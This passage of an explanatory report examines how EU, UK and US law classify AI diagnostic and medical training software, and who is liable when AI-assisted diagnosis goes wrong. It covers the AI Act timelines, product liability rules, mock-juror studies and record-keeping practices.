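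In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to medical device law that would move some software into lower classes. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) points out that some makers would then no longer need a notified body. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* describes the change as modest, because almost all medical device software would stay in Class IIa or above. Under either account, software that looks for heart attacks and torn aortas is unlikely to be in the lowest class.

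### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act applies in addition to medical device law and puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI system that is itself a medical device is high-risk if a notified body must assess it, so its device class also largely determines whether these duties apply.

Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, ignore or override its output, and stop it. The Act also requires makers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, though in the tissue experiments awareness gave limited protection. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of these rules requires a person to approve every diagnosis, so the Act doesn't ban stand-ins.

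Annex III of the Act, a separate list of high-risk uses, includes AI that assesses students. It covers systems that evaluate what students have learned, including when the results steer their further learning. It also covers systems that decide admissions, assess what level of education someone should receive, or monitor exams for cheating. A tutor that scores a student's differential diagnosis and uses the score to choose the next case would probably qualify as high-risk, even if it never awards a grade.

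A maker can avoid the high-risk rules for a system on this list by documenting that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural task. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. A tutor that keeps a running estimate of each student's skill, as good teaching seems to require, probably profiles students.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

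| Date | What applies or is due |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Organisations that make or use AI must address their staff's AI literacy |
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation takes effect and softens that duty: they must support AI literacy but needn't guarantee any particular level |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit where product law already gives equal protection |
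| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for the uses in Annex III, including education |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A training tool that falls outside medical device law could face the AI Act's strict rules eight months before a decision aid does. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the earlier date applies to education.

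In December 2025, the Commission proposed moving medical devices out of the Act's main framework, but Parliament and the member states' governments agreed on 7 May 2026 to keep them fully within the Act, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. The dispute may return, because the proposed revision of device law would make the device rules the primary framework (Taylor Wessing, *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, 2026). Human oversight is among the duties that the Commission may limit by August 2027, so makers can't yet be certain what Article 14 will require of a diagnostic system.

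Buyers should check when a product first went on sale. If a manufacturer lawfully sold even one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling that product without meeting the AI Act's high-risk rules until the design changes significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a diagnostic system in 2029 that nobody has assessed under the Act, although medical device law would still apply. Replacing the underlying language model would probably count as a significant change.

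### The United Kingdom

Great Britain regulates devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU directives that had no Rule 11. Some diagnostic software that needs a notified body in the EU could therefore enter the British market on its maker's own declaration. The government has planned to move such software into higher risk classes, and makers should check the current position with the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules, so the December 2025 proposal, described in the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*, matters there too. The AI Act doesn't apply in Great Britain, but a British company that sells its system in the EU must comply with it.

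### One product under three declared purposes

Suppose a company has a language model that turns a written account of chest pain into a list of possible diagnoses. It could sell the model to medical schools, emergency departments or the public.

| | Training tool | Decision aid | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose | Students practise on invented cases | Emergency doctors get a list for a real patient | People at home find out what is wrong and whether to call an ambulance |
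| US device law | Not a device | Device, because the decision is urgent | Device, because the user is a patient |
| EU device law | Not a device | Device, probably Class IIb or III | Device, probably Class III |
| EU AI Act | High-risk if it evaluates students, from 2 December 2027 | High-risk, from 2 August 2028 | High-risk, from 2 August 2028 |
| British device law | Not a device | Device | Device |

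The company could start selling the training tool to American medical schools immediately. It wouldn't have to show a device regulator that students learn anything from it, so it would be up to the schools to run the unaided tests described earlier.

The company would generally need FDA authorisation before selling the decision aid. In the EU, it would need clinical evidence for every medical claim and a certificate from a notified body. It could try to avoid the FDA's process by restricting the product to non-urgent clinic visits, but EU device law would still apply. If the system also ranked waiting patients by urgency, the earlier AI Act date could apply, because Annex III includes emergency patient triage.

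An app that stands in for a doctor can't use the American exemption. The FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk patient software, but an app that might tell someone with a torn aorta that she has reflux is unlikely to qualify. The developer also has to show that patients can use the app safely on their own, since no doctor will correct a badly worded answer.

### What "for education only" achieves

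The simplest way to claim the first column is to put "for education only" on the screen. This label has some legal value if it is true. For software that displays medical images at meetings or in talks with patients, the FDA gives the example of a permanent on-screen notice that the product is not for diagnostic use. Such a notice records the maker's purpose and warns users against other uses.

But a notice can't override what the maker says or does elsewhere. In the EU, a product's intended purpose depends on promotional and sales materials and statements, as well as the label and instructions. In the United States, the federal intended-use regulation, 21 CFR 801.4, also allows the FDA to consider a product's design and the circumstances in which the maker distributes it. These can include the maker's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose the maker doesn't advertise.

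A resident might enter a real patient's findings into a chest pain tutor that carries the notice on every page. That alone doesn't make the tutor a medical device, and the maker may never learn of it. The next section covers who pays if the patient is harmed.

If the maker publishes the resident's grateful story on its website, adds a button that imports hospital records, and offers emergency departments a discount, a regulator could reasonably conclude that it intends doctors to use the tutor for diagnosis, regardless of the notice.

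A hospital can also take on the maker's duties. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider, the Act's term for the party with those duties. Once the high-risk rules apply, an emergency department that officially adopted the tutor for real patients could become its provider.

A maker that wants an education-only product should design it so that it can't be used on new patients. For example, the tutor can offer a fixed library of cases and no field for entering others. Teachers would need the maker's help to add a recent case, but the education-only notice would match what the product can do. Makers of general chatbots can't restrict their products this way. They may declare no medical purpose, but doctors and students can still ask the chatbot for a differential diagnosis at any time, and device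 law does little to control that use.

### What to monitor after launch

The duty to watch for harm also depends on whether the product is a device. In the EU, makers must collect information on how their devices perform and report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or 10 if someone dies. The AI Act will also require makers of high-risk systems to have a monitoring plan, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on it, with an optional template. Hospitals will have to monitor how these systems work and keep their automatic logs for at least six months. If a system appears to present a serious risk, the hospital will have to stop using it and alert the maker.

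American makers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that a device may have caused. Hospitals must report deaths within ten working days. But these duties don't apply to software that meets the decision-support exemption, so a hospital that uses it needs its own system for collecting errors and reporting them to the maker.

Incident reports will miss many diagnostic errors. If a doctor follows bad advice and sends a patient home, the record shows the doctor's diagnosis, and nobody may think to blame the software. Errors of omission are even harder to trace because the system gave no advice to record. The hospital therefore needs to compare a random sample of cases with the patients' final diagnoses, and to save what the system displayed at the time.

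It should also watch for changes that could make the original approval, exemption or test irrelevant:

- **The version.** The maker should announce every change to the model before it takes effect, including changes by another company that supplies the underlying model.
- **The patients.** A system tested on adults may start receiving teenagers' notes when a nearby children's clinic closes.
- **The inputs.** A new feature that reads the electrocardiogram tracing instead of the written report would cost a product its American exemption.
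- **The users.** Login records can show students opening a tool meant for doctors, or doctors opening the students' tutor during a night shift.
- **The time spent.** If doctors accept most suggestions within a few seconds, they aren't reviewing the basis for them, and the decision aid may have become a stand-in.

Someone at the hospital needs the authority to switch the system off when one of these checks fails, without waiting for the maker or a regulator to agree.

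## Deciding who answers for a wrong diagnosis

Device rules govern what a maker may sell, but a patient already harmed by a system usually has to sue to get compensation. Suppose a 61-year-old man has a chest CT scan after a car accident. The scan shows a small spot in his lung, an early cancer, but the report mentions only a broken rib. Eighteen months later he coughs up blood, and the cancer has spread. Who should pay depends on how the cancer was missed.

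### Negligence and product liability

Negligence depends on how a person or organisation behaved. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) explains that a patient in the United States or Germany has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. A breach means falling below the standard of care, which *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from an American surgeons' society, defines as the skill and care of a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty in similar circumstances. Missing a cancer isn't automatically negligent, because competent radiologists miss some too.

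American juries usually decide whether care met the legal standard, after hearing experts hired by each side. German judges rely heavily on an independent, court-appointed expert. English courts apply the Bolam test, under which a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way. The test still applies when doctors use AI, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the law firm's commentary on a statement by legal experts.

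The man must also show that an earlier diagnosis would have helped, and the usual standard is "more likely than not". If prompt treatment would have given him a 70% chance of a cure, he can probably meet that standard. If the chance was only 40%, he might get nothing, although some American states compensate patients for the lost chance itself.

Under product liability, the patient has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but often doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. It has long been unclear whether these rules cover software. UK law doesn't clearly define AI systems as products, according to New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI*, and American law varies by state.

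### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's computers or in the cloud. The new rules cover products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a later update that substantially changes a system makes it a new product.

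A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts have to consider foreseeable use, including lapses in concentration, so a maker may need to allow for radiologists who search less carefully when a detector marks nothing. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. If a product is meant to prevent harm, its failure to do so also counts against it. This applies to smoke alarms, and a cancer detector seems similar. But a detector that finds nine cancers in ten, as its maker promised, will miss some while working as designed, so a single miss doesn't prove a defect.

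Once the patient has made a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The court will presume a defect if the maker doesn't comply, or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules, such as by lacking legally required logs. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The maker can still rebut any of these presumptions.

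A maker can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured patient, and it doesn't owe the patient less because a doctor was also careless. It can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence. A hospital that builds its own system, or substantially modifies one it bought, can be liable as a maker.

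Some countries are late in writing the directive into national law. Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December 2026, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Until a country does so, its patients generally can't rely on the directive in a claim against a private company.

National law still governs negligence claims against doctors and hospitals. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want the proposal back, while the centre-right opposes new rules.

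### One missed cancer in four situations

The table lists what the man would have to prove about each party's conduct or product, in addition to proving that it caused his injury.

| Situation | Clinician | Supervisor | Hospital | Maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician follows wrong advice | A competent radiologist would have reported the spot anyway | Carelessly approved a trainee's report | Its employee was negligent, or it chose or monitored the system carelessly | The system was defective |
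| Clinician overrules right advice | A competent radiologist would not have dismissed the alert | Carelessly approved the dismissal | Its employee was negligent, or it left too little time to check alerts | The alert was hard to see, or false alarms had made alerts useless |
| Former student applies a false rule | A competent doctor would have known better | The teacher owed a duty to future patients and carelessly let the rule stand | Its employee was negligent | The tutor was a defective product |
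| Stand-in errs | No clinician to sue | Someone had agreed to oversee the service and did so carelessly | It was careless to use the system without a doctor | The system was defective, or the maker was careless |

**The clinician follows wrong advice.** The detector misses a spot, and the radiologist reports none. She has to answer for her own reading but, according to *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology*, not for technical errors in the device, at least in the EU. Experts might disagree about whether to compare her with a competent radiologist working alone, who might have seen the spot, or with competent radiologists using the same detector, many of whom might have missed it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that there are few precedents on AI and malpractice, so it is unclear which comparison courts will choose.

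In the United States, the maker might avoid liability altogether. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the maker of a tool that screened for heart abnormalities wasn't liable in an Alabama wrongful death case because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Under the new EU rules, such a clause wouldn't block the patient's claim.

**The clinician overrules correct advice.** The detector marks a spot, but the radiologist decides that it is an old scar. The alert is evidence that the spot was visible. Her defence is good if an earlier scan showed the same spot at the same size, but poor if she never looked for an earlier scan. Sánchez points out that failing to use AI doesn't yet count as negligence, because its use isn't customary enough. However, *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* argues that not using a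 highly accurate system could eventually become a breach of duty, and that overriding one could carry significant liability.

**A student learns a false rule.** Twelve years earlier, an AI tutor taught the radiologist that smooth-edged spots in the lung never need a follow-up scan. She sees the man's spot, applies the rule and leaves it out of her report. The claim against her is simple, because a competent radiologist would know that the rule is false. The claim against her old teacher is much harder, since the man was never the teacher's patient and it is doubtful that a teacher owes a duty to everyone a student will one day treat. (If a student had missed the spot while working under supervision, the supervisor could be liable in the ordinary way.)

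Suing the tutor's maker might be harder still. Under the EU directive, software is a product but information, such as the contents of an e-book, is not. A false rule written by a tutoring program could be seen as either. The maker would also argue that the doctor had had twelve years of other teaching in which to unlearn the rule. Claims also expire ten years after a product goes on the market. The limit is 25 years when an injury is slow to show symptoms, but that exception doesn't seem to cover a long gap between a lesson and a mistake. The doctor and her employer would probably have to answer for the tutor's error.

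**The software stands in for a clinician and makes a mistake.** If software reads the man's scan and wrongly sends him an all-clear, his claim falls on the maker and on whoever offered the service. An NHS trust, which runs hospitals in England, couldn't just blame its supplier, because it can't delegate its duty of care to patients, according to Clyde & Co. In China, only a qualified physician may make the final diagnosis, according to *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*, so using the software this way would break the rules.

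An American court may soon consider a similar case. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening clot in his lung. He also accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). OpenAI says that the chatbot isn't meant to replace medical professionals.

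The man could be unable to sue anyone successfully. If the software performed as well as the public was entitled to expect, and the hospital took reasonable care in choosing it, his cancer may be one that a good system misses. The EU directive lets countries run compensation schemes for people harmed by defective products when nobody liable can pay, but he couldn't show that the software was defective.

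### Experiments with mock jurors

Most malpractice cases settle out of court, so researchers have used hypothetical cases to study how jurors might judge doctors who use AI. The results are relevant to settlements too, because lawyers settle cases partly based on what they expect a jury to do.

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University and elsewhere published the best-known experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They asked 652 people to judge a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and another 682 to judge one who missed lung cancer. Each person read one of five versions of the case and said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The figures below, from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, show how many sided with the patient.

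| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It missed the problem too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It missed the problem too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found the problem, but 50% of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. In the brain case, participants were 16.6 percentage points more likely to side with the patient when an AI had found the bleed than when there was no AI. When the AI had also missed it, they were not significantly less likely to side with the patient than when there was no AI.

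Telling participants the AI's error rates made them more lenient toward the radiologist. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic until they learn that it makes mistakes, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In the lung case, though, the two error rates lowered the share siding with the patient by only about 7 and 6 percentage points, and differences that small could be due to chance in groups of roughly 136.

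It is also odd that the 50% figure helped the radiologist in the brain case. If half of all alerts are real, the flagged scan had an even chance of showing a bleed, which is a strong reason to look again. Participants may have taken "wrong half the time" to mean the alert was worthless.

The same team then tested whether the radiologist's workflow mattered. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who overruled a correct alert for a brain bleed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the alert, 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the alert, 74 of 140 (53%) did. The experiment can't show whether the second reading or the independent first one made the difference. AJMC (2026) notes that it is also unknown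 whether reading twice would help a radiologist when the AI misses the problem.

Other experiments concerned treatment rather than diagnosis. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 American adults judged a doctor whose patient was harmed after the doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, whom they included because physicians serve as court experts in Germany. The case involved a chemotherapy dose for ovarian cancer. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

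| AI's recommendation and doctor's response | American adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 |

Doctors were rated least reasonable when they rejected both the AI's advice and standard care. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, accepting or rejecting it made little difference to the rating. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law doesn't necessarily discourage doctors from using AI. That seems fair, but even the lowest average rating was above the middle of the scale, and the results are ratings rather than verdicts.

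All these participants judged a short written case. Real jurors hear from experts on both sides and argue with each other before deciding, which could weaken or strengthen the effect of an AI's opinion.

### Following advice to be safe in court

These results give radiologists a reason to act on an alert even when they think it is false. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," Baird says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Suppose a radiologist dismisses 100 alerts and is right about 98 of them. Those 98 patients avoid an unnecessary scan or biopsy without knowing it, while the other two may sue. Ordering a follow-up for all 100 is safer for the radiologist, but it causes patients anxiety and adds expense.

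Legal pressure pushes doctors mostly towards more testing, not towards obeying the AI in everything. A radiologist worried about a scan the AI has cleared can order another test at little legal risk. Hospitals that want doctors to resist wrong advice should therefore look most closely at what happens to false alerts.

Changing how much doctors have to pay wouldn't necessarily fix this. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents an economic model in which doctors may use AI too little when liability is moderate, because they worry about being sued. When liability is large, the AI's maker has more reason to invest in accuracy, and doctors may then rely on the AI too much. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that doctors' liability and makers' investment need to be considered together.

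### The clinician as a moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person shields the system and its maker from blame.

A radiologist could be blamed for an AI's mistake because only the radiologist signs the report, even though the hospital chooses the detector and sets the number of scans per shift, and the maker decides when the detector raises an alert. The Medical Protection Society, which defends British doctors accused of wrongdoing, warns that clinicians could become a "liability sink" for AI's mistakes, as Patient Safety Learning reports. Many doctors expect to be held responsible. "I think, ultimately, it's still going to be the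 doctor," says a psychiatrist in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*.

An experiment with 199 Americans, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), supports part of the charge. Participants divided the blame for an accident among the victim, the AI's user, the organisation that deployed it and the AI itself. About a third gave the AI some of the blame. When they learned that an AI can't legally be at fault and had to divide the blame again, they often moved its share to the user and the victim. For a hospital's detector, the user would be the radiologist.

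The argument for requiring a licensed person to remain answerable for a wrong diagnosis is that patients need someone who owes them a duty and can explain the decision. Software also has no licence to revoke, and a doctor who could always blame the AI would have less reason to check it.

These are good reasons for doctors to explain their decisions and answer for their own carelessness, but much weaker reasons to hold a doctor responsible for an error that nobody in that position could have caught. If a hospital gives a radiologist one minute per scan, the hospital should answer for errors caused by the lack of time. The AI's maker should answer for a defect that no reading of the scan would have revealed. A doctor who had an earlier scan available and didn't open it has a weaker case for avoiding blame.

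### What professional bodies and lawmakers have decided

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. The American Medical Association (AMA) wants to limit that responsibility. Its brief gives doctors, developers and healthcare organisations separate duties, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). In November 2026, the AMA called for laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended harms a patient. It also wants organisations to answer for the errors of any AI product they require doctors to use.

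The second proposal bases liability on control, since a doctor who has to use a system didn't choose its risks. The first depends on who defines "as intended". If a maker's instructions tell doctors to verify every result, the maker could argue that any doctor who missed an error wasn't using the product as intended. The AMA also represents doctors, who would benefit from the protection.

American states have passed narrower laws. Texas requires practitioners who use AI in diagnosis to review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it, and Illinois prohibited AI therapy in 2025, according to an announcement cited in a second AJMC article (2026).

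According to NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims, NHS indemnity in England covers employees who use AI to diagnose NHS patients, even outside approved processes. The indemnity doesn't cover the cost of defending criminal charges of gross negligence. Sánchez cites a report that NHS Resolution has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

Complaints to regulators about AI use are still rare. Patient Safety Learning reports that the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, received eight in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026. Only two of the eight from 2025 led to an investigation.

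### What to record when making the diagnosis

Without a record from the day of the scan, the man can't tell which of the four situations he is in. If the system flagged the spot and the log has gone, the radiologist may seem to have followed wrong advice. For each diagnosis, the hospital should be able to recover the following:

| Record | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| System, version and role | Chest detector 4.2, used as a decision aid | Whether an update introduced a fault |
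| What the system received | Today's CT scan, no earlier scans | Whether it lacked information the hospital held |
| What it displayed, and when | One spot marked at 14:07 | Whether the radiologist had a warning |
| The clinician's first view | "Broken rib, small spot in right lung", 14:05 | Whether they formed an independent view |
| The decision and the reason | "Same size as in 2023, no follow-up" | Whether the reason was sound |
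| Supervision | Resident's report, approved by a senior doctor who opened the scan | What the supervisor checked |
| Working conditions | 61st scan of the shift | Whether the hospital allowed enough time |

Software can capture nearly all of this automatically. The clinician only has to write their first view and the reason, which should be a finding about the patient rather than agreement or disagreement with the AI. Sánchez similarly recommends that clinicians record a reason for accepting or rejecting advice other than the fact that the system gave it.

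One of the ten doctors interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried about how documenting a decision to accept or reject AI advice would affect their liability. Such a record can expose a careless decision, but it can also prove that a doctor read the scan before seeing the alert, which seemed to help the radiologist in the mock trial.

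The hospital should also keep its contracts, a list of the uses it has approved (as NHS Resolution advises) and the error rates it has measured for each version. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping automatic logs is too short. The man's cancer was discovered after 18 months, and the EU directive would give him three years to sue from when he knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was responsible. It would be safer to keep these records for as long as the patient's medical file.

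Medical schools also need to record which version of an AI tutor each student used and what it taught them. If the tutor teaches a false rule, the school can then find the students who saw it and correct them before they apply the rule to patients.
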